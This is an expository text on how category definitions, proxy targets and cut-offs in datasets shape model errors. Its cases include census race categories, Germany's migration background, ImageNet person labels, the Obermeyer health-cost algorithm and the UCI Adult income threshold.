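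The mushroom dataset sorts species into edible and poisonous, and its compiler counted those of unknown edibility as poisonous. Classifiers regularly reach 100 percent accuracy on its 8,124 samples from 23 species, which means they can separate the mushrooms that the field guide recommended from the ones it didn't. The dataset can't test whether they recognize poisonous species, because its "poisonous" class includes the unknown ones.

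A third label, for species of unknown edibility, would have avoided this with almost no extra work. An app for foragers could still have merged those species with the poisonous ones, and a toxicologist could have left them out. Users of a dataset can merge fine classes but can't recover them from coarse ones, which is a good reason to record fine classes when in doubt. However, fine classes take more work to label and leave fewer examples in each class. When the data describes people, they can also make members of small groups easier to identify.

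### Apartheid and torque

Bowker and Star also examine South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, which required officials to assign every resident a race, broadly White, Coloured, Asian or Native. Under other laws, this classification determined where people could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry. The Act defined a White person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, but it excluded people who looked white and were accepted as Coloured. Because appearance and reputation did not always match, members of the same family could be assigned different races. Some officials pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it would fall out. Bowker and Star point out that the state presented its categories as scientific, while officials applied them by roughly comparing people with a typical member of each group.

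One of their cases is Sandra Laing, whose parents were both classified as White by the state. In 1966, when she was ten, her school expelled her because she looked Coloured, and officials reclassified her to match. The next year, the law changed to give more weight to descent, and she was classified as White again. As an adult, she tried to be reclassified as Coloured because the law did not allow a White woman to live with her Black partner and their children.

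Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the twisting of a life when someone's biography conflicts with their official category. People whose lives fit the categories don't feel it. Torque can occur without any clerical error, since officials could have applied the rules of the day correctly each time they changed Laing's racial classification. The harm came from how schools, police and courts used the category. A label in a training dataset doesn't cause such harm by itself, and a person whose photograph is mislabeled may never know. The label begins to matter to them when somebody uses the trained model to decide who gets through a gate or gets a loan.

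### People who change when others classify them

The philosopher Ian Hacking separated "indifferent" kinds, such as mass, from "interactive" kinds, such as social class. An object's mass stays the same whatever physicists call it, but people can learn how others classify them and change in response, and the classification may then need revising. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality, which doctors had rarely reported before the 1970s. As the diagnosis spread, patients learned what it involved and began to report more personalities than earlier patients had, so doctors revised their description of the condition.

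When people in a category change their behavior, a model trained earlier will have learned labels that describe how they used to behave. Pardo-Guerra argues in *Machine Demons* (2026) that better data collection cannot solve this problem, because instability is part of what makes a category social. He may be right, but the speed of the change matters, because there is plenty of time to retrain a model if a category drifts over thirty years.

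Looping is also hard to recognize in statistics, because a change to the form alone can make the number of people in a category jump.

### "Some other race" in the US census

The 2020 US census asked about Hispanic or Latino origin in one question and about race in another. The federal standards then in force defined five races: White, Black, Asian, Native American (including Alaska Natives) and Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians). They treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity that people of any race may have. The standards had no "other" category, but Congress requires the Census Bureau to offer "Some Other Race", according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023).

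The residual category, "Some Other Race", became the second-largest racial group in the country in the 2020 census. It held 49.9 million people, alone or in combination with another race, compared with 46.9 million for Black or African American, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021). About 45.3 million of them were Hispanic, and many had answered the race question with "Mexican" or "Puerto Rican". Many Latinos see their heritage as part of their race and not only as an ethnicity, according to Boston Indicators, a research group, but the race question has no category for it.

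Category boundaries can look odd from outside. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Over Half a Million People Self-Identified as Brazilian in 2020 Census* (2023) explains that coders counted "Lebanese" as White because the standards define White people as having origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. They counted "Brazilian" and similar terms as Some Other Race, whichever of the form's write-in areas they appeared in, so a person who ticked White and wrote "Brazilian" counted as multiracial. Another 83,307 people wrote only "Biracial", which matches none of the five races, and they counted as a single race, Some Other Race.

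The number of people counted as Some Other Race and at least one other race rose by 733 percent between 2010 and 2020, while the number of Hispanic people counted as White alone fell from 26.7 million to 12.6 million. Some of them may have come to see themselves differently, as Hacking would predict, but the Census Bureau attributes most of the change to a new question design and new coding, and considers the new figures more accurate. In 2024, the sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao called the rise in multiracial Americans fictitious, because the coders had treated national origins as racial identities. Their objection seems strong for people who ticked one box and wrote their family's country of origin on the line below it, but it is weaker for people who ticked Some Other Race themselves.

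The bureau then removes the residual category, Some Other Race, for some purposes. Birth and death records may not include it, so the staff who estimate the population between censuses need a version of the census without it. Jensen (2025) sets out the steps in *2020 Modified Age and Race Census (MARC) File*. If a person has Some Other Race and another race, the bureau drops Some Other Race. If a person has only Some Other Race, the bureau assigns a race using information from a member of the household. In the original procedure, if no household member could supply a race, the bureau took it from a neighbour of similar age and the same Hispanic or non-Hispanic origin.

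Shortly before the release planned for September 2024, staff found that this last step had produced implausible age distributions for many of the groups. For people whose race had come from a neighbour, they instead used earlier census or survey answers and other government records, and then a statistical model that predicts race from age, Hispanic origin and whether the person lives in an institution or other group housing. The bureau released the file in March 2025.

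| Answer to the race question | Published census count | Modified file |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "Lebanese" | White | White |
| Ticks White and writes "Brazilian" | White and Some Other Race | White |
| Writes only "Mexican" | Some Other Race | A race from a household member, an older record or the model |
| Writes only "Biracial" | Some Other Race | A race from a household member, an older record or the model |

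Jensen reports that the model fixed the age problem, which is good evidence that the staff removed a processing error. It doesn't show that the people concerned would accept the races assigned to them. About 27.9 million people were counted as Some Other Race alone.

Leaving people in the residual category also hampers health research. Luisa Borrell, an epidemiologist, says in KQED's *The 'Some other race' group was not supposed to be this big* that researchers cannot identify who these people are, and that the group will drop out of tables of mortality and other health outcomes. The modified file lets researchers include them, but only under another label. A team that trains a health model on death rates by race may therefore be relying on races that another model assigned.

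### Germany's "migration background"

German official statistics don't record race, so researchers who study discrimination often use "migration background" instead. The Federal Statistical Office introduced this category in 2005 in its microcensus, a compulsory survey of about 1 percent of the population. People have a migration background if they or at least one parent did not acquire German citizenship by birth. The office works this out from questions about birthplace, arrival, citizenship and naturalization, and from information about parents, without asking people how they see themselves.

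*Who Counts in Official Statistics?* (James, Thompson and Hendl, 2025) explains that Germany's "migration background" category was first meant to identify people from immigrant families. Citizenship no longer did this reliably, because many immigrants already held German passports and a reform in 2000 let some children of foreigners become German at birth. Migration background identifies these people better. Researchers and ministries then began to use it as a proxy for race or ethnicity, meaning that they recorded it in place of what they wanted to measure.

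The category serves that purpose badly because it misses some people and wrongly includes others. A Black German whose parents both had German citizenship by birth has no migration background, while a white German who has lived in the country since birth has one if a parent is Swedish.

Suppose a rate of unfair treatment is p₁ for members of racialized minorities (groups whom others treat as racially different) and p₀ for everyone else, and let D = p₁ − p₀. Let a be the share of minority members among people with a migration background, and b their share among people without one. If migration background itself makes no difference to the treatment, the rate is p₀ + aD in the first group and p₀ + bD in the second. The gap that a researcher would measure is

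(p₀ + aD) − (p₀ + bD) = (a − b)D

With invented values of a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and D = 20 percentage points, the measured gap is only 10 points. A company that used migration background to check a hiring model for racial discrimination would miss half of the discrimination. This result depends on the assumption, because if employers also reject applicants for having foreign qualifications, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than D.

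Germany has serious reasons for not asking about race. Many Germans believe that official population statistics helped the Nazis to select, deport and murder their victims. The microcensus is mandatory, so people might not be able to meaningfully refuse the question, and a future far-right government could misuse the answers. James and colleagues acknowledge this but conclude that the category's weaknesses outweigh its strengths. They argue that the lack of data helps to hide discrimination, which in turn reduces the pressure to collect it. Each One Teach One, a Black German organization, has responded by running its own survey, the Afrozensus.

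### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet, a 2009 collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, got its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists and psychologists at Princeton began in the 1980s. WordNet groups nouns by meaning, so "beagle" comes under "dog", and ImageNet's makers looked for pictures to match each noun. This worked well for nouns such as "beagle", but WordNet also contains thousands of nouns for people, including slurs, and words such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac" that refer to something no photograph can show.

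ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures for each category from search engines and asked online workers whether each picture fit. A worker could reject a particular picture of a "loser" but had no way to record that the category itself made no sense for pictures. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put a program online that applied labels, some of them insulting, from ImageNet's person categories to people's selfies.

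Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, who included several of ImageNet's creators, reviewed 2,832 person categories and judged 1,593 of them unsafe, meaning offensive or potentially offensive depending on context. They decided to remove those categories and about 600,000 pictures. They also asked workers how easily each of the remaining 1,239 words brought an image to mind, and only 158 scored at least four out of five.

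The first of these reviews depended on a value judgement about which words demean people. The second was closer to a validity test, since someone could consider the word "kleptomaniac" inoffensive and still agree that a model can't learn to recognize a kleptomaniac from an image.

Most models trained on ImageNet never learned to predict these labels, because developers usually train on a subset of 1,000 categories. Only three of those are kinds of people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver). Crawford and Paglen showed that a model trained on bad categories will apply them to anyone, but their program is poor evidence about what the typical ImageNet model learned.

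### Race labels in fairness research

Researchers usually test whether a model is fair by comparing its results across groups, so they need data on which group each person belongs to. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue that the field treats race as a fixed attribute of an individual, when it depends on history, institutions and how other people see someone.

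Researchers have argued for years about error rates by race in ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the reoffending software, without knowing how anyone assigned the races. ProPublica took defendants' races from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The office's list of races resembled the census list but had no category for Pacific Islanders, and it treated Hispanic as a race. In the main sample, 343 defendants were recorded as "Other", compared with 31 as Asian and 11 as Native American. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified people. Police records elsewhere may rely on a person's own answer, on state files or on an officer's impression, and the same person's race can change from one record to another.

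This doesn't make ProPublica's finding wrong. Random mistakes in the race column would tend to make two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than the one reported. But if officers' impressions of race depended on the charge or the neighbourhood of the arrest, the reported difference could be either too large or too small.

The problem extends beyond COMPAS. Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs examined 60 papers published at a leading fairness conference between 2018 and 2020. Few papers described how their racial categories were chosen, and even fewer justified the choice. Some used inconsistent ideas of race within a single analysis. In 2021, Zaid Khan and Yun Fu trained classifiers on several face datasets with nominally equivalent racial categories and compared the results. They found that the racial system differed substantially from one dataset to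 another, so a model that is fair to "Asian" faces in one dataset may not be fair to "Asian" faces in another. Practice may have improved since these studies.

Hanna and colleagues want researchers to choose the aspect of race that matters for their question. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did something like this in 2018 when they tested commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. They considered race labels too unstable, so they sorted the faces by skin tone, which is closer to what a camera records. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. But skin tone would be a poor measure for studying landlords who turn people away because of their names.

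### Whether to record race at all

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) describe a dilemma for designers. Using racial categories helps to entrench them, and they are unequal by design because states created them to rank people. But if designers ignore race, their systems will reproduce existing inequality, and nobody will be able to measure it.

Removing race from a dataset can hide a disparity without eliminating it. COMPAS did not use race as an input, yet its error rates differed by race. Journalists could discover this only because the sheriff's office had recorded defendants' race.

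The US government may soon do something similar to the census. In September 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) proposed rules that would restrict demographic questions and end those about race and ethnicity, which every census since 1790 has included in some form. The bureau argued that the count should be "colorblind" and that race is immaterial to it. Civil rights advocates and researchers warn in NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) that the plan would endanger the data used to enforce the Voting Rights Act and other protections against discrimination. The proposal's supporters can fairly reply that allocating seats in Congress requires only a count of people, but governments and researchers use the census for much more than that.

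Using categories can also entrench them, though this danger is harder to measure. Benthall and Haynes trace how the US census once counted "quadroons", people it classed as one-quarter Black, and by 1930 had settled on the rule that any African ancestry made a person "Negro". Courts, markets and neighbours enforced the same rule until many people of mixed ancestry accepted it. This history is strong evidence that a state can entrench a category by attaching rights to it, but much weaker evidence that recording race in a fairness audit has the same effect. The more immediate risk of recording race is that someone will use the data to find people, as US officials used census data to locate Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War. Auditors can reduce that risk by storing race separately from the model's inputs, limiting access and publishing only totals.

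Benthall and Haynes propose a way around the dilemma. An algorithm would look for patterns of segregation in where people live or whom they know, without using race labels, and designers would then apply fairness rules to the groups it found. The groups would be based on an actual inequality instead of an official list of categories, and they could change as segregation changed.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the method would work. Police officers and employers respond to race as they perceive it, so a substitute for racial categories could miss the discrimination. Groups based on housing may not suit a study of courts or schools. People would probably read the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results despite scientists' warnings. Somebody would also have to decide how many groups to look for and which kinds of separation count. The method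 may work best alongside racial categories, to find disadvantaged groups that the official list has missed.

### Models that use behaviour instead of categories

Some sociologists think this problem is disappearing from machine learning. An older credit dataset might describe each borrower by job type, marital status and a few other categories. A newer one can contain every purchase, phone call and movement, and the model is trained to find whatever combination predicts repayment. Nobody has to fit the borrower into a category such as "skilled employee".

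This is a fair description of the inputs to some models, but the people who train a credit model still have to label past borrowers as good or bad risks. Those categories have boundaries, and some people fall outside them. For example, applicants whom the lender turned away have no repayment record and so no label. Pardo-Guerra argues more broadly that machine learning ultimately relies on classifications already fixed in its data, and that these come from only part of the world's experience. He notes that race means something different on British and American census forms.

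Old categories can also return in a model's output. Facebook once let advertisers choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", with options for African Americans, Hispanics and Asian Americans. Benthall and Haynes recount that the company inferred this affinity from the pages and posts users had engaged with, without asking their race, and that its representatives insisted ethnic affinity was not the same as race. ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to exclude these groups from housing advertisements, which is illegal in the United States.

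The sociologists are right that behavioural data make unfairness harder to prove. If a lender knows only a stream of purchases and locations, an outsider has no groups to compare, so someone has to add the categories back to test for unfairness. Removing a category from a product doesn't prevent discrimination, either. After Facebook withdrew its ethnic affinity option, Till Speicher and colleagues showed that advertisers could still discriminate on the platform.

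## Targets and cut-offs that stand in for what is wanted

A lender that has records of every purchase and phone call its past borrowers made still has to choose what its model should predict. The recorded quantity it chooses, such as the number of payments a borrower missed in two years, is the target variable. If the lender wants to know who will be in financial trouble, missed payments are a proxy for that. The lender may also set a threshold, or cut-off, and label everyone with three or more missed payments a bad risk. Later, it will need another threshold to decide what predicted risk is too high for a loan.

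Each of these choices can move a model's mistakes from one group of people to another. Suppose the lender predicts profit instead of missed payments. Borrowers who often pay late may look like good customers, because late fees are profitable. If irregular wages make late payment common in one part of town, its residents will get more loans under the new target, including some they would be better off without.

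A proxy distributes errors unevenly when it tracks the construct better for some people than for others. The COMPAS data on reoffending are an example. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the labels record whether police arrested someone again. If 400 of 1,000 released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but police arrest 200 of them in one district and 100 in the other, the labels will show reoffending rates of 20 and 10 percent. A model trained on these labels will rate people from the first district as twice as risky on average, and a fairness test that uses the same labels will not reveal the problem.

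Thresholds matter most to people near them. If the threshold is an income of $50,000, a model that overestimates incomes by $2,000 will still classify someone on $15,000 correctly, but it will misclassify someone on $49,000. Errors therefore tend to concentrate in whichever group has more members close to the threshold.

### Predicting the cost of care instead of the need for it

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

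Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely see more of a commercial product than its output, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the target and data on the patients' later health. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White.

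The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital's programme automatically identified for enrolment the patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

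The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol than White patients with the same score. The blood test results are useful evidence because they don't depend on what a doctor wrote down, while a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

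Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, so an auditor who looked only at spending would have found little sign of bias. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The gap in health appears because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide the transport or time off work that patients may need to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust of the health system and to how doctors perceive Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care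 than those assigned to a White doctor.

A simplified calculation shows how a model can predict spending perfectly and still rank patients badly by need. Suppose each chronic condition adds k dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient costs d dollars less than a White patient with the same number of conditions. A White patient with n conditions then costs kn, and a Black patient with m conditions costs km − d. They get the same score when

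m = n + d/k

If k is $2,000 and d is $1,800, a Black patient would have to have 0.9 more conditions than a White patient to reach the same score. Improving the model's accuracy doesn't remove this gap, because the formula already assumes perfect predictions.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

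| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, and none did terribly on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last, so the choice of target mattered more than a developer might conclude from the three middle columns alone. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about a quarter less of total costs, a drawback for anyone who cared mainly about spending.

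The study's best-known figure, an increase in the share of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, came from a simulation, not from changing the target. Starting with the original software's ranking, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This used the patients' actual health, which was not available to any model in advance. The increase from 14.1 to 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

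Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting cost. Part of the programme's purpose was to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, but they note that these programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that only wants to save money.

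The software's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. Cost was a biased measure of need, which people can recognise without agreeing on values. But choosing between avoidable cost and chronic conditions is a contested value judgement, because a hospital has to decide whether to put savings or illness first. Even the count of conditions is a proxy. It gives high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure and misses undiagnosed illnesses. Need is itself a proxy for benefit, since the programmes are based on the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from extra care, and some very sick patients may gain little.

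### After the study

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues described this as a first step and hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

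On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about the software, which Government Technology identified as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that the state had opened an investigation, and that the departments had called the results unlawful in their letter, whether or not they were intended.

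In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. The request may have had little to do with this study, because doctors were also arguing about formulas that explicitly adjust for race, such as one for estimating kidney function. Removing race is at least a possible remedy for such a formula, but not for the cost software, which never used race.

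### A line at $50,000

Unlike in the health programme, where the target was the main problem, the main problem in UCI Adult was the cut-off. Researchers have used this dataset for decades to test machine learning methods. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker made it from the March 1994 round of the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, and donated it to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), in 1996. It has 48,842 rows, one per person, with columns such as age, education, occupation, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000.

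The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A program that always answers "below $50,000" is therefore right about 76 percent of the time overall, 88 percent for Black people and 89 percent for women. The paper also reports the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple standard model, for the same groups.

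| Group | Always answering "below" | Logistic regression | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about 76% | 85.0% | 9.0 |
| Black people | about 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 |
| Women | about 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 |

Machine learning models often do worse for disadvantaged groups, but on the Adult dataset they appear to do better. Most of this apparent advantage comes from where the income cut-off falls. Predicting that everyone earns below the cut-off is wrong for about 24 of every 100 people, and the model eliminates roughly 38 percent of those errors. Among Black people, it eliminates only about 28 percent of the errors that the same prediction would make.

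A model with high accuracy can also miss many of the few people above the cut-off. Ding and colleagues trained a stronger model, built from many small decision trees, on their own version of the data. Its overall accuracy was 86.4 percent, but it identified 58.0 percent of the White people who earned more than $50,000 and only 46.5 percent of the Black people who did.

Where the line is drawn also affects how unfair a model looks under some definitions of fairness. Demographic parity, a common one, requires a model to put equal shares of each group above the line. Let F_B(t) be the share of Black people who earn no more than t dollars, and F_W(t) the same share for White people. A model that classifies everybody correctly then has a parity gap of

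(1 − F_W(t)) − (1 − F_B(t)) = F_B(t) − F_W(t)

The gap is zero if t is below or above everyone's income, because the model correctly puts everybody on the same side of t. In between, the gap depends on how the two income distributions differ at t. A researcher can therefore make the same society and an equally perfect model look more or less unfair by moving t.

### Rebuilding Adult

Researchers who used the Adult dataset could see that its income cut-off was $50,000, but they couldn't try another one because the dataset records only whether each person's income was above it. To recover the dollar amounts, Ding and colleagues had to find the data's source. The documentation listed it only as "1994 Census database", which could refer to several products. The documentation of a related dataset pointed them to the Current Population Survey.

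The survey file had more than 400 candidate variables, and there was no list of the ones Kohavi and Becker had used. For each column in Adult, the researchers picked likely variables, translated their codes and checked whether every row in Adult had an exact match in the survey. They matched 13 of the 15 columns exactly. The country-of-birth column matched once they recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown", though nobody has explained why this was needed. Only a column of statistical weights had no exact match. The rebuilt dataset has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, and includes each person's income in dollars.

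With the actual incomes restored to the data, Ding and colleagues varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model at each value. They also tested three well-known methods for making a model fairer. One changes the data before training, one adds a constraint during training, and one adjusts the predictions afterwards.

The results changed considerably as the cut-off moved. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, probably because few people earn more than $50,000, so a method needs to change fewer predictions to equalize the groups. The trade-off between demographic parity and equal opportunity also changed. Equal opportunity requires a model to find the same share of the actual high earners in each group. At high cut-offs there were so few high earners that the researchers could hardly tell which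 method best achieved it.

This undermines claims, based only on Adult, that a method makes models fairer with little loss of accuracy. By 2021, more than 300 papers on fairness had used the dataset. Fabris and colleagues surveyed fairness research presented between 2014 and mid-2021 and found 118 articles that used it, more than any other dataset. They call the task "contrived" because predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 has little social use, and they think Adult and the next most used datasets are popular partly because they appeared in influential early papers. Researchers with a new method have good reason to use an established dataset, because reviewers expect a comparison with older methods.

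The $50,000 cut-off is a round number in a dataset created to compare learning algorithms, not to study fairness, and it doesn't seem to reflect anyone's view about who deserves what. It affected what researchers believed about their methods rather than directly denying anyone a loan, but anyone who later relied on those methods would have inherited the mistake.

The sister dataset, KDD Census-Income, also uses a $50,000 cut-off, but its creators warned that they had applied it to total personal income, while Adult used adjusted gross income, a tax measure that subtracts certain items. Someone with a total income of $52,000 and $3,000 of deductible retirement contributions would be above the cut-off in KDD Census-Income and below it in Adult. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) quotes the creators' warning but still describes the two prediction tasks as the same.

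### The replacement keeps the line

Ding and colleagues also built new datasets from the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. One of them, ACSIncome, has 1.66 million people in its 2018 version, and the default task is to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. The team kept that cut-off so that researchers could substitute ACSIncome for Adult, but users can easily change it with the accompanying software, and the team also provides versions with other cut-offs.

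Statistical offices keep old definitions for a similar reason, to preserve comparisons with earlier figures. But the comparison with Adult is weaker than it looks, because incomes rose between 1994 and 2018. The same dollar cut-off is now much closer to the middle of the distribution, and always answering "below" is right only 63.1 percent of the time on ACSIncome. The two datasets also select people by somewhat different rules, which may account for part of the change. The 20-minute cut-off in a companion task about commuting is easier to defend, because the team chose it to match the median travel time.

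More data did not remove the disparity. The model trained on ACSIncome identified 66.5 percent of White high earners and 51.7 percent of Black high earners. The gap was 14.8 points, compared with 11.5 points on the rebuilt 1994 data.

Another solution is to remove the cut-off and train models to predict income in dollars. That could work well for research on prediction. A programme with a limited number of places would still need a cut-off, but its managers could choose one to suit the programme and change it without collecting the data again.

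### How data scientists choose a target

Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning a vague goal into something a model can predict. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent eighteen months observing a corporate data science team do this. The team kept revising its task as it learned which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict. Passi and Barocas describe the process as a negotiated translation between what an organization wants and a concrete prediction task.

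Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same process in other workplaces. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose targets in past projects. The interviewees also worked through an invented project, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk", and said which of the available outcomes would make a good target. They then saw how accurately a model could predict each outcome and could change their choice.

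"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees usually started with data collected for another purpose, whereas social scientists are supposed to define a construct and then collect data to measure it. They weighed a target's validity against how well a model could predict it, its simplicity, its cost, and whether it would work at other sites.

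Interviewees often chose targets that were easier to predict over targets that better measured what they wanted. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but it proved hard to predict. The interviewee switched to kidney disease, which was so closely related to lab results already in the data that it was unclear whether the model had learned anything beyond the target's definition. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more if the model were going to be used in a clinic.

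People sometimes choose a simpler measure because their colleagues will accept it more easily. A data scientist at an education company built a measure of student "engagement" that combined several outcomes. Engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it showed that a new feature hadn't helped. The data scientist went back to a single outcome that the engineers and managers regarded as "hard data", despite thinking the combined measure was more valid.

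Guerdan and colleagues found that people were flexible about validity but often had fixed limits for predictive performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this difference to predictive performance being a single number, while judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. If so, a team can reject a valid target because its model scores 0.68 and approve a doubtful one because its model scores 0.75, without deciding that prediction matters more than validity.

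Some targets also contained judgements that their makers may not have noticed. One interviewee, who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students, used test scores to predict each student's high school grades and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. Students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework, and the measure also correlated with who stayed and graduated, which is some evidence that it works. But a student who works night shifts will also get lower grades than her test scores predict and is more likely to drop out, and calling this a lack of work ethic blames her for it.

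Another common shortcut is to copy an earlier project's target, which Guerdan and colleagues call "piggybacking". One interviewee proposed predicting whether applicants would get a college grade average above 3.0 because other admissions projects had done so. Copying a target makes it easier to compare results with earlier work, as the makers of ACSIncome wanted to do, but it also copies any flaw in that target.

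Interviewees did consider validity. One had a model that accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease, then realized that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everybody. The accuracy figures could not have exposed this flaw, because they came from the same tested patients. No fix seemed workable, so the interviewee ended the project.

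The interviews show which trade-offs people make but not how often. The researchers recruited fifteen people through their own professional networks, and people who agree to discuss how they measure things may be more careful than most.

### When a proxy is good enough

Despite these problems, developers often have nothing but proxies to work with. Hospitals already hold claims data for every insured patient, whereas examining each one thoroughly would take years. Better measurement can also harm the people it is meant to help. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a maths tutoring platform, could have asked schools for more tests but didn't want to take up more of the students' class time. Developers also have good reason to consider predictability, because even a perfectly valid target is no use for directing help if no model can predict it.

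Whether a proxy works depends on who is affected by its errors. Put the proxy P and the construct H on the same scale and let e be the difference between them, so that P = H + e. Under squared loss, the best prediction of the proxy from the recorded features X is

E[P | X] = E[H | X] + E[e | X]

If the last term is the same for everyone, each score is off by the same amount and the model ranks people as it would if trained on H. A hospital that wants to help the sickest 3 percent would pick the same patients either way. If the last term varies with X, the ranking can change. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, e was lower for Black patients. The model's inputs did not include race, but past spending and other features can carry much of the same information.

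Adding inputs to a model can therefore make its results worse. If people who live far from a clinic spend less on care but are just as ill, adding distance to the model improves its predictions of cost but pushes remote patients down the list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health-cost case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model selects.

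Developers can check a proxy if they have a better measure for even a few people. Guerdan and colleagues call this "bridging". An interviewee wanted to know whether changes to an online learning platform helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. The interviewee's team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students handled an early lesson, compared its estimates with the available scores, and then used the model for everyone. This was a sensible use of a proxy, especially since no student's future depended on it. The proxy could still fail if the schools that supplied scores were unusual, so a team should compare it with the better measure separately for each group it cares about.

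Checking possible targets for bias can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing them before anyone builds a full model. In a test comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, the paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target. The sample had equal numbers of Black and White patients.

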